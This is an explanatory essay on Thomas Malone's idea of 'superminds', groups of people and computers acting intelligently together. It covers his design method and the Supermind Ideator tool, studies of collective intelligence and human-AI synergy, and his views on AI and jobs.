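# Thomas W. Malone's "superminds": humans and AI as collective intelligence

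## What is a supermind, and how does Malone propose to design one?

Thomas W. Malone is a professor of management at the MIT Sloan School of Management who studies how information technology changes the way people organise work. He has degrees in applied mathematics, engineering and psychology, and worked as a research scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. At MIT he founded the Center for Coordination Science and is the founding director of the Center for Collective Intelligence. Collective intelligence here means the intelligence a group shows as a whole, as distinct from that of its members. According to his MIT Sloan faculty page, his 1987 article predicted many of the major developments in electronic business over the next 25 years, including electronic buying and selling. He summed up two decades of his research in *The Future of Work* (2004) and published *Superminds* in May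 2018.

The book starts from the claim that groups, far more than individuals working alone, produced almost everything humans have achieved. Malone therefore thinks it is a mistake to judge AI mainly by comparing one machine with one person, and better to ask what a computer adds to a group.

Malone defines a supermind as a group of individuals "acting together in ways that seem intelligent". The members can be people, computers or a mixture. Examples in the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Supermind Design Primer* (2021) include companies, governments, labour markets, scientific communities, the editors of Wikipedia and the US economy. The host of a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, a programme of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, gave another example: a Starbucks at 7:45 on a Tuesday morning, where orders arrive from phones while baristas read screens and talk to each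 other.

A lot hangs on "seem". Malone judges a group by how it behaves, so a firm can qualify without having a mind or any experiences of its own. It need not behave well all the time either: the Primer's wording is that these groups seem intelligent "at least sometimes". But the definition does need an observer with some idea of what the group is trying to do. Malone (2018), in *Superminds*, a slide presentation of the book's argument, defines specialised intelligence as the ability to achieve specific goals in a given environment, and general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in different ones. If that is what intelligence means, nobody can call a group intelligent without first attributing a goal to it, and observers may disagree about the goal. A social network that keeps people scrolling looks clever if its purpose is to sell advertising and rather stupid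 if its purpose is to inform them. (Malone and colleagues have also tried to measure group intelligence directly, with a kind of IQ test.)

### Five ways for a group to decide

Malone sorts superminds by how they make decisions. The table's definitions come from the Primer, and the examples from *Shaping a collaborative future*, an interview in Asian Management Insights.

| Form | How the group decides | A computer's part in it |
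|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Members delegate decisions to individuals in the group | Google's algorithms make the operational decisions behind each set of search results; people manage, train and maintain the algorithms |
| Democracy | Members vote | In a "liquid democracy", people vote directly on the issues they care about and delegate the rest to human proxies or to computers |
| Market | Buyers and sellers agree in pairs, and the group's decision is the sum of those agreements | Programs trade automatically in financial markets alongside people |
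| Community | Members reach an informal consensus that rests on shared norms and reputations | Bots and people edit the same Wikipedia articles |
| Ecosystem | Whoever has most power prevails, and the fittest survive | Computers shift the balance of power, for instance through autonomous weapons |

Malone told MIT CSAIL Alliances that every real company combines these forms, with a hierarchy, a kind of labour market and several communities. The forms sometimes conflict, as when managers order a change and it stalls because communities on the shop floor don't want it.

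Technology matters here because the forms of supermind differ in how much communication they need. A hierarchy needs few links, with problems passed up and directions passed down. A democracy needs everyone to know the question and express an opinion, and somebody to count the results. This gives the group more knowledge and more perspectives, but it takes so much effort that citizens vote on most things only every few years. Computers reduce that effort, which makes some forms practical where only a hierarchy was practical before. A manager who inherits a hierarchy may therefore have inherited a solution to a communication problem that no longer exists, though Malone does not conclude that groups should vote on everything.

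Prediction markets are one form that software makes cheap to run. Participants buy and sell shares in forecasts, such as that September sales will fall between 1,500 and 1,600 units. A share pays $1 if the forecast comes true and nothing if it doesn't. If the share trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. Malone says these markets often predict product sales and elections more accurately than other methods.

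### Five mental processes

Malone lists five processes that any intelligent system needs, whether it is a person, a computer or a group. Before acting, it must decide what to do, which usually requires creating some options. It will do both better if it can sense the world around it and remember the past, and over time it can learn to improve at all of these.

The slides apply the list to a company's strategic planning and give each process its own mixture of people and machines. Contest webs, which are linked online contests, create the options by letting people combine small proposals into larger ones. In a climate example, proposals on energy supply feed into national plans, which feed into a global plan. Prediction markets help to decide among the options, large-scale data analysis does the sensing, and a store of generic strategies serves as the memory. "Cyber-human learning loops" improve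 the whole arrangement with use. Malone calls the result a "cyber-human strategy machine". The sketch is fairly speculative, but it shows how the list can turn a vague goal like "use AI in strategic planning" into a question somebody can answer, such as "what could help us remember which strategies have worked before?"

### From humans in the loop to computers in the group

Malone would start with the human groups that already do the work and add computers to them, under the slogan "computers in the group". People who worry about automation often ask instead for a "human in the loop", a person who supervises or corrects a mostly automatic process.

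The Primer distinguishes four roles a computer can take. As a tool, like a spreadsheet, it stays under constant human control. As an assistant, it can work without constant attention and may take some initiative, as a spelling corrector does. As a peer, it does the same kind of work as the people around it, like a bot that handles simple transactions and refers the others to human colleagues. As a manager, it assigns tasks and evaluates work, and software that routes calls in a call centre already does a little of this.

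Malone expects computers to make groups smarter through both AI and hyperconnectivity, which means connecting people to each other, and often to computers, at a scale and in ways that were impossible before. Wikipedia is the standard example. Its value comes from letting a vast number of strangers work on the same text, and very little of it comes from clever software. Malone makes a similar point about Google Search and ChatGPT, which would be of little use without the millions of pages that people wrote and put online. *Superminds*, the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's page for the book, describes hyperconnectivity as "perhaps even more" important than AI in making groups smarter.

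### The design method

Supermind Design turns this way of describing groups into a procedure for inventing new ones. The Primer divides the work into defining a problem, generating ideas and evaluating them. For the first two steps it supplies six questions, which it calls moves. Zoom In, Zoom Out and Analogise resemble techniques in many other design methods. The other three come from Malone's framework. Groupify directs the designer to the five forms, Cognify to the five processes and Technify to the available technologies.

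Designers apply the moves in chains, where each answer becomes the next question. The Primer's example, about depression in Japan, begins with "How can a doctor diagnose depression?" Groupify turns the doctor into a doctor's office. Zooming out twice gives a healthcare system and then a society, and zooming in on society gives communities. Technify turns communities into online social networks. Cognify narrows "diagnose" to "sense", and a final Technify leads to machine learning that detects signs of depression in how people communicate online. A real session should produce dozens or hundreds of such ideas, most of which the designers will discard.

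That chain leaves out Analogise, but a problem from Singapore's Changi Airport can go through all six. Malone told Asian Management Insights that the center was using the method there to look at aircraft turnaround, the time between a plane's arrival at the gate and its departure. During that time, passengers get off, others prepare to board, and crews refuel the plane and move baggage and food. The questions used here come from the Primer, but the answers are illustrations and don't come from MIT or the airport.

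- *Zoom In* (what are the parts or types?): The parts include unloading, refuelling, catering and boarding. One type is the turnaround of a plane that landed late, which may need a different plan from one that landed on time.
- *Zoom Out* (what is the bigger picture?): A turnaround is one link in an aircraft's day. Perhaps the airline needs a departure time it can rely on more than it needs a faster turnaround.
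- *Analogise* (what is this like?): The Primer's recipe is to generalise and then come back down somewhere else. A turnaround is a case of preparing an expensive asset for its next use, and so is readying an operating theatre between patients. Hospitals can lay out the next patient's instruments in advance, so could ground crews stage the next flight's equipment before the plane lands?
- *Groupify* (what kinds of group could do this?): Suppose one coordinator now gives the orders, which is a hierarchy. In a market, airlines with tight connections could bid for a spare baggage crew. In a community, crews from different contractors could post delays to a shared channel and build up reputations for accurate warnings.
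- *Cognify* (which mental processes does it need?): Somebody must sense which tasks are finished, remember where this flight usually loses time, create alternative sequences, decide which plane gets the spare crew, and learn from the gap between the plan and what happened.
- *Technify* (how could technology help?): Cameras could detect when refuelling ends, and software could send every crew a revised departure time. As an assistant, the software would warn the coordinator. As a manager, it would reassign the crews itself.

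An engineer would probably have started with the last answer. The earlier moves give a better idea of what the cameras are for (reliability more than speed) and who should see the forecast (every contractor, as well as the coordinator). They do not show that the forecast would be accurate or that contractors would report their own delays honestly. The Primer covers evaluation briefly, suggesting asking people, building a simple prototype, or rating the ideas on dimensions such as time, cost and quality.

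The moves also don't follow from a theory that fixes how many there should be. Slides by Malone (2019) have a longer list that includes Verbify, Specialise and Incentivise. *Supermind Design*, the method's web page from the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, mentions seven moves, and the Primer tells users not to worry about skipping some. The moves are prompts for people who are stuck, so it makes sense to test them by whether people who use them come up with better ideas.

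For several years the evidence on that came from case studies. Takeda Pharmaceuticals and Deloitte Consulting have used the method, and Singapore's National Robotics Programme has tried it. *Using a supermind to design a supermind* (Laubacher, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2020), which Malone co-authored, describes university researchers and corporate executives designing a healthcare concept together. A case like this shows that busy people can use the method and benefit from it, but not what they would have invented without it.

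### The Supermind Ideator

The center put the method into software, which made a better test possible. The Supermind Ideator (Rick, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2023, *Supermind Ideator*) runs the moves automatically on a large language model, at first OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A user types in a problem and chooses "Explore Problem" or "Explore Solutions". The first applies the general moves and some experimental ones, such as looking for what the problem statement leaves out. The second applies Groupify, Cognify and Technify. A "creativity" setting controls how random the output is.

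The team also trained the model further on about 1,600 real cases of organisations solving problems in unusual ways, each labelled with a Groupify or Cognify move. One result was that the system invented companies. Given the problem of retraining workers displaced by automation, it described a fictitious Swiss logistics firm called Travida and its crowdsourcing platform, Morpheus. Rick and colleagues regard such inventions as more a feature than a bug, since users want inspiration and can discard what they don't like, and the interface labels them "possible (maybe fictitious)". That seems right for starting a brainstorm. It is more of a concern later, because a real precedent is also evidence that an arrangement worked somewhere, and users could mistake an invented one for such evidence.

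Forty professionals, mostly with at least 10 to 20 years' experience, thought aloud while trying the system in sessions of about 45 minutes. They generally liked it. One complained that it kept suggesting more efficient ways to handle the stated problem when the real answer was to address its causes, which is what Zoom Out is supposed to help users do.

In a controlled test, Heyman, Rick and colleagues (2024), in *Supermind Ideator*, compared people using Ideator with people using ChatGPT and people working alone. The Ideator users' ideas were significantly more innovative than those of either comparison group. Since the ChatGPT users also had a language model, the result suggests that Ideator's advantage came from the prompts, extra training and interface the center had built around its model. But these comparisons can't separate the effects of those additions, or show that Malone's five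 forms mattered more than having any structured routine. A natural next step would be to compare Ideator with a version that uses a different creativity method.

A related project with the consulting firm Accenture shows in more detail how such a test works. *Using Supermind Design and Generative AI to reinvent the Future of Work* (Laubacher, Heyman and colleagues, 2024) reports two pilots from late 2023, one with participants from the online platform Prolific and one with about 100 Accenture staff. Some participants proposed ways to match employers with people who want work. Others rated how innovative the proposals were, meaning both creative and useful, from 1 ("Not at all innovative") to 5 ("Extremely innovative"). The pilots tried out a design with four conditions: people alone, people with ChatGPT, people with Ideator, and Ideator alone, which is needed to find out whether people add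 anything to what Ideator produces. The results tended to favour Ideator but were not statistically significant on every dimension, and the team concluded that a rigorous answer would take hundreds of participants.

Later work on other tools supports the general finding but adds a problem. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with generative AI were somewhat more creative than people without it (Hedges' g = 0.27, where g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). That loss of diversity is a problem for a method that relies on generating many ideas to find a few good ones. Ideator's separate moves might protect variety by pushing users in different directions, or a hundred users might all receive the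 same few suggestions about markets and communities.

All these numbers are dated, because Ideator ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, and much stronger models have since replaced both. The 2024 result doesn't show whether a stronger model would need less scaffolding or make better use of it.

### Is the concept too broad?

One objection to Malone's concept of a supermind is that it is too broad. It covers Google, Wikipedia, a coffee shop and the US economy, and if nearly every group that gets anything done is a supermind, we learn almost nothing about a group by calling it one. The ecosystem category adds to the problem because it can include any group that has no hierarchy, vote, market or consensus.

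Malone treats the breadth as a strength. He told Asian Management Insights that almost all human groups fall under at least one of the five forms, usually several at once, which makes the framework useful for analysing groups and finding ways computers could make them smarter. On the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast, he also argued that the kind of supermind affects the outcome, using the example of a phone that keeps interrupting its owner. Companies funded by advertising compete for attention, he said, because advertisers are their real customers. If subscriptions funded them instead, they would have more reason to do what their users want.

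This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the five forms rather than on the word "supermind", and the example doesn't fit them very well. Advertising and subscriptions are both markets. They differ in who pays, which the list of forms doesn't cover, though the Incentivise move on the 2019 list might have. Letting several forms operate at once also makes it easy to explain any outcome afterwards, because obedient staff can be attributed to a strong hierarchy and disobedient staff to a community that resisted. To predict whether staff will obey, one would need to know how strong each form is in a given firm, and the five definitions don't provide that.

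The framework looks weak as a theory of why groups succeed or fail. It works better as a checklist, because a checklist doesn't have to explain anything. A manager who has only thought of the turnaround coordinator as someone who gives orders may find it useful to ask what a market would do, even if they conclude that it would do no good.

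## Do groups of people and AI outperform their members?

A checklist can suggest a new kind of group without showing whether the group would perform well. To study group performance, Malone and his colleagues first tested whether some groups of people are generally smarter than others. They later compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone.

### An IQ test for groups

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and IQ tests measure whatever underlies this. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, including Malone, looked for the same pattern in 699 people working in groups of two to five.

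In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The team used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain many correlated scores. One factor, which they called the collective intelligence factor, accounted for 43% of the variance, and the next for only 18%. In the second study, of 152 groups, the figures were 44% and 20%. The first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50% in tests of individuals, so groups looked much like people in this respect.

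Each group in the first study also played checkers against a computer, and the team left that result out when calculating the factor. The factor predicted how well groups did at checkers (a correlation of 0.52), but the average IQ of a group's members did not (0.18, not statistically significant). The second study used an architectural design task in the same way. IQ predicted how well people did on it when they worked alone, but average IQ didn't significantly predict how well groups did.

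Groups tended to score higher on the factor when their members were better at reading emotions in photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26), when members took more equal turns speaking (−0.41 between the factor and the variance in speaking turns), and when a larger share of members were women (0.23). The share of women seemed to matter mostly because women scored higher on the eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the factor, though many managers would have expected them to.

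Other researchers have had trouble replicating this result. According to a review of the dispute in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025), Bates and Gupta (2017) found that members' own intelligence explained much of the factor and that none of the three correlates was significantly related to it. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalyzed six published samples and concluded that the factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. They also suspected that low effort had inflated the factor. Groups that don't try will do badly at everything, and a few such groups can make scores on different tasks correlate even without a general ability.

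Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data did not support this explanation. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), again including Malone, answered with more data in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooling 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together predicted it best, ahead of the members' individual skill and the group's make-up.

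That did not settle the matter, partly because of who had done the studies. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt, including one by Rowe, had failed at least in part. Across eight samples, the factor's correlation with performance on other tasks was 0.26, so it accounted for about 7% of the variance. That is a much weaker correlation than the checkers result suggested, but stronger than the one for members' average IQ, which was 0.06 in the studies that measured it.

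The factor may also not cover every kind of task. Blanchard and colleagues describe a comparison of earlier experiments in which a single factor appeared only for tasks with a clear strategy and one correct answer. If that is right, the factor may not cover strategic planning, which is one of the things Malone most wants superminds to do. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) now think that a hierarchical model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning fits the 22 studies better than the alternatives.

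Some small groups are probably better than others across a range of tasks, and hiring clever members is probably not enough to create such a group. But even a perfect IQ test for groups would only compare groups with each other. The group with the highest score could still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

### Two standards for people with AI

Malone and his colleagues distinguish human augmentation from human-AI synergy. Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone, and synergy means that they also do better than AI alone. A mediocre chess player who consults a strong chess program will play far better than before, which is augmentation. If the player sometimes overrules the program and is usually wrong to do so, there is no synergy, because the program would win more games without the player.

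Malone's stated goal requires synergy. He told Asian Management Insights that the question is how to connect people and computers so that they act "more intelligently than any person, group, or computer has ever done before".

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, speed or ratings of quality. To pool them, researchers convert each result to Hedges' g, the measure Holzner and colleagues used for creativity:

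g = J × (average of the combination − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is pooled from both groups, and J, the small-sample correction, is slightly below 1. If people alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 76.4, then g is about 0.64. The baseline is people alone for augmentation, and for synergy it is whichever did better in that experiment, people alone or AI alone.

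In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So on the measures the experimenters chose, it would usually have been better to use only the person or only the AI than to combine them.

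Results varied widely around the average. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, synergy was negative (−0.27). In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, it was positive (0.19), but this estimate was based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero. The relative ability of people and AI mattered more. The combination beat both when people were better than AI (0.46), but did much worse than AI alone when AI was better (−0.54).

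### Knowing when to trust the AI

One set of experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis shows this difference especially clearly because the researchers kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Both combinations were more accurate than people alone, by 14 percentage points for the reviews and 9 for the birds. But adding people to the AI made its results worse on the reviews. The AI alone got 27 of every 100 reviews wrong, and the combination got 31 wrong. On the birds, the combination got 17 more of every 100 right than the AI alone.

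People did have something to contribute on the reviews. If their mistakes and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Someone who always knew which one to believe could have reached those scores. The people classifying birds came within five points of that score, while those judging reviews fell 19 points short of theirs.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on themselves and when to rely on the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding who is right when the AI disagrees with them. The meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis directly, but it would explain why adding a weaker human partner so often lowers performance.

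Later work suggests that people can learn this judgement if given the chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. The typical study ran a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

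Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (g = −0.31). When they also got feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), though it came from only 24 effect sizes and its confidence interval included zero. Perhaps explanations make the AI more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people need to see outcomes before they can tell when it is right. None of the studies randomly varied whether participants got feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

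### The 2026 update

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis classified images or predicted outcomes. They were not generative, so they could not hold a conversation or draft a report. The obvious objection was that people would work better with newer systems.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, tested this with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review, and found the same pattern.

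| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | g = 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | g = 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Against the better of the two | g = −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | g = −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |
| Dividing the work | No significant effect | More augmentation and more synergy |
| Explanations from the AI | No significant effect | More augmentation |

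The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that generative AI is a worse partner, because the confidence intervals overlap a good deal and the new figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Still, the new result counts against the hope that using generative AI would be enough to produce synergy.

The second figure is based on few effect sizes, which is a problem for the whole field. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came with a measurement of AI working alone. Without that measurement, the other results can show that AI helped people but not whether the people helped the AI.

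The change on division of labour matters most for Malone, because it suggests that how a group organises its work affects the result. In 2024 the team had only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. By 2026, experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). This evidence is encouraging but weak. The team tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 could easily occur by chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways. The team calls these analyses exploratory and asks for controlled experiments.

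AI agents carried out nearly all of the review. The researchers set the inclusion rules in advance and assembled 1,759 initial records. Agents then followed citations in both directions from every paper that qualified, which brought the total to 15,495. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, read titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, on GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full texts of those papers, accepted 420 and extracted the numbers. The process repeats on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new papers appear.

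The checks on this were small. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A separate agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, re-examined 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. Finding no such errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but up to about one paper in ten could still contain them. It is also little evidence about relevant papers the search missed.

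### Is the process to blame?

Vaccaro and colleagues do not think the negative average makes combining people with AI a bad idea. They argue that synergy requires people to be better at some parts of a task, AI to be better at others, and the group to give each part to whichever does it better. Most experiments did not try to divide tasks this way. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision.

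Some evidence for this reply comes from Berger and colleagues, who point out that synergy is well documented when a statistical rule combines independent judgements from people and AI. In Malone's terms, a person who hears the AI's advice and then decides is running a very small hierarchy, while the statistical rule is closer to a weighted vote. If the vote does better with the same members, then the form of the group matters, as Malone says.

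Anyone can blame the process after any disappointing result, so that explanation needs a test. A fair one would randomly assign people to divided and undivided versions of the same task, and also run the AI alone on it. If the AI alone still beat well-divided work, blaming the process would be harder to defend.

It may also get harder to defend as AI improves, because dividing the work only helps if people are still better at some of it. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of its experiments probably used models weaker than current ones. If the 2024 pattern holds, a stronger model should help people more but leave them less to add. Newer models could offset this if they make it clearer when people should overrule them, but the pooled results can't show whether they do.

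Using the better partner's score as the only standard has drawbacks. Relying on that partner alone requires knowing in advance which one is better, whereas the meta-analyses pick the winner afterwards. When the two are close, this slightly inflates the baseline, because the winner may just have been lucky. Average accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. In radiology or bail decisions, a person who slightly lowers the average but catches a few disastrous errors may be well worth having. Where the law or ethics rules out full automation, augmentation is the more useful measure.

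The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, where combining the two has the most to offer. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence had already run an experiment of this kind with GPT-3, an early large language model, according to its *Generative AI and Collective Intelligence*. With GPT-3's help, 100 programmers produced software 27% faster. Another 50 people who could not program also used GPT-3 to do the task, which neither they nor GPT-3 could have done alone. They did it about as well as the programmers and at lower cost.

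The synergy was real, but it depended on GPT-3's limitations in 2022. Current models can write and test software without a human partner, so a repeat of the experiment would have to test whether the non-programmers still added anything.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small laboratory experiments, often with one person and one AI system working on a short task chosen by the experimenter. Malone's main examples are companies, markets and Wikipedia, where much of the work is coordinating many people and deciding what to aim for. Researchers can't easily compare a company's results with and without its staff over the same year. The research on human groups suggests that how members work together would matter in these larger groups too, but the groups studied had two to six members, all human.

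## What does Malone expect AI to do to jobs?

Malone expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. But if a person and an AI system often do worse together than the better of the two would alone, an employer has a reason to use only the better one, which means dropping the person where the AI is better.

### The case for relaxing

Malone said in a 2018 interview with Baskin (*In ‘Superminds,’ an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs*) that people "should probably relax" about losing their jobs to machines. He argued that past automation had not caused lasting mass unemployment because it let people and machines do new things together. He thought jobs would disappear more slowly than many people expected, and that new ones would probably outnumber those lost. He still wanted to retrain displaced workers, match them to vacancies more effectively and, if necessary,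 give money to those who could no longer support themselves.

Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020) reviewed the history of American jobs in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a research brief for an MIT task force. In 1800, 90% of Americans worked in agriculture. That fell to 40% by 1900 and under 2% by 2000, while jobs in manufacturing and then services grew. People can easily see which jobs are about to disappear but struggle to imagine the new ones. Hardly anyone in 1970 could have predicted that the country would need wind turbine technicians and information security analysts. Since people never seem to run out of new things to want, Malone and his co-authors expected the pattern to continue.

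They admitted that the transition could be rough. During the Industrial Revolution in Britain, workers' real wages took several generations to grow, so a correct long-run forecast can be little comfort to people living through the change. They also left open whether the new jobs would need high, medium or low skills. In recent decades, most job growth in rich countries had been in high-skill and low-skill work.

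Their proposals went well beyond retraining. They wanted to expand post-secondary education on the scale of the early twentieth-century movement that built American high schools as farm work declined. They suggested new "guilds", whose members would pay in a share of their income in good times and receive a guaranteed minimum in bad times. This would give each guild a financial reason to train its members and find them work. They also suggested that government could create jobs directly through a "Digital WPA", named after the New Deal agency that employed people during the Depression. They asked businesses to use AI with their staff to get new or better results, rather than to replace workers. On universal basic income, they only set out what supporters and critics think.

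The historical argument depends on people still being better or cheaper than machines at something. A tractor could plough a field but couldn't work in a factory or keep a firm's accounts, so people who left farming could find other work. If AI could do most of the new jobs as well as the old ones, displaced workers might not be able to. Malone and colleagues included a similar caveat when they predicted new jobs "unless there is a sharp break with the past", but they thought human-level AI was probably many decades away. Until then, they expected people to keep an advantage in social skills, unpredictable physical work, common sense and dealing with unfamiliar situations. They wrote this in 2020, when GPT-3 was new. AI agents now handle a good deal of non-routine work on computers, so common sense and flexibility protect workers less than they did then.

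### A family tree of work

The brief offered only rough rules for predicting which tasks AI would take on. In March 2026, Malone's center published a much more detailed paper, *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026), which Malone co-authored. It builds an ontology of work activities, a family tree with about 40,000 entries.

The team began with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 20,000 activities from more than 900 occupations. Many entries combine several activities, so a language model split them into verb-object pairs, which the team calls atomic activities. For example, "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" became "Acquire supplies", "Distribute supplies" and "Store supplies". The database produced 40,825 pairs, but only 15,989 were distinct, because many jobs share the same activities.

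The same verb can mean different things, as in making a chart and making a customer feel welcome, so the model then matched each verb to a definition in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. WordNet also records which verbs are more general than others, and the team used this information to arrange the activities into trees. They grouped the trees under three headings: acting on information ("Think"), acting on physical objects ("Do") and acting with other people or activities ("Interact").

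People edited the result heavily, because words can be related without the work being similar. WordNet puts typing under writing, for example, but someone can type random characters without writing anything, so the editors moved it. They wanted activities on the same branch to be alike in ways that matter for AI. O\*NET lists inspection tasks in three parts of its hierarchy, whereas the new tree puts them all under "Inspect". A researcher who learns that computer vision can inspect equipment then has a reason to ask whether it can inspect shipments.

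The team then used the tree to classify AI applications and robots. They took descriptions of 13,275 AI applications from a website called There's an AI for That and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to assign each application to the most specific activity that covered its main use. To check the results, seven of the researchers classified 30 applications by hand and rated about 81% of the model's answers as good as their own or better. Two researchers with expertise in robotics classified the robots by hand, using industry figures for the 20.8 million installed in 2024. More than three-quarters of those were floor cleaners.

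The last step was to infer where else AI might be useful. The team assumes that an activity usually inherits its AI applicability, meaning whether AI can perform it, from the more general activity above it. The branch for writing runs from "Act" through "Act on information" and "Create information" to "Write". Below that are "Write report", "Write email" and tasks as specific as writing a grant application for a research project. If many AI products help people write, then AI can probably help with the grant application, even if nobody sells a product for it.

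A specific activity can override what it inherits. Most mammals give birth to live young, but the platypus lays eggs. In the same way, AI is highly applicable to writing in general but much less so to a deeply personal love letter, and any narrower kinds of love letter would inherit the lower value. (A language model can certainly produce a love letter. The trouble is that the recipient wants one from the sender.)

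### What the map shows

Cai and colleagues compared software with robots by estimating the market value of both. They found that 1.6% of activities accounted for over 60% of the value. Information work accounted for 72%, half of it from creating information, while physical work accounted for only 12% and "Interact" for 48%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some activities, such as transferring information, belong to more than one branch.

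This shows what people buy, which is weak evidence of what AI can do. The team classified each application by its main activity, so a general-purpose chatbot counts in one place however many things people do with it. If such a chatbot can already plan a budget, there may be little point in selling a separate budget planner, and "Create budget" could look empty because AI is good at it. Similarly, a task that AI does well and almost for free may contribute very little market value.

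The gaps on the map are hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues suggest that an activity may have no products because the technology can't do it, nobody would pay enough for it, or nobody has thought of it. The software list also stops in July 2025, and the robot data exclude military robots and self-driving passenger cars. The researchers call their numbers imperfect estimators and leave testing the predictions to later work.

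Knowing exactly what AI can do would not be enough to predict job losses. The classification does not distinguish software that replaces a worker from software that helps one, though the team plans to add this distinction. Most jobs also combine many activities. Malone, Rus and Laubacher noted in their brief that when cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work, banks kept about the same number of tellers, who became more like salespeople.

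The effect on jobs also depends on how much customers buy. The number of workers an industry needs is roughly the amount it sells divided by the amount each worker produces. If AI doubles what each worker produces and sales stay the same, half the jobs disappear. If lower prices double sales, the number of jobs stays the same, and if sales triple, the industry needs 50% more workers. Output per American farm worker grew nearly fifteen-fold in the second half of the twentieth century, but people could not eat fifteen times as much food. The ontology has no data on demand, so it could not be used to predict whether jobs in an occupation would follow the path of the tellers' or the farmers'.

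### Malone's position in 2026

Malone still sounded fairly relaxed in April 2026. "I do think many people are overestimating the rate at which jobs will change," he told The Guardian, according to his MIT Sloan page. He pointed to earlier predictions about the dotcom boom and self-driving cars that had overshot. He also said that a company in financial trouble can tell a better story by blaming AI for its job cuts.

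The same month, Malone commented on AI and jobs in a Boston Globe column about a much more alarming forecast by researchers at Tufts University. *More swell news on the AI Front* (2026) quotes the column as saying the researchers estimated that over 207,000 Boston-area workers were likely to lose their jobs to AI within five years. According to MIT News's summary of the column, Malone thought health care jobs were relatively safe because some industries demand empathy, ethics and teamwork. He also said that robots still could not match the dexterity of human hands, according to passages reproduced in *Is AI coming for your job?* (2026).

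In July he signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement organised by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others. It warns that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks, and its signatories ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI towards complementing people. More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and the total was nearing 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

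Malone's two views are consistent, because he told The Guardian what he thought was likely, while the statement describes what could happen. Someone can think a house fire unlikely and still buy insurance. Other signatories also stressed the uncertainty. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the economist Michael Spence gave uncertainty about the size and timing of the effects as a reason to act. The request to complement people was not new for Malone, who had asked businesses for much the same thing in 2020.

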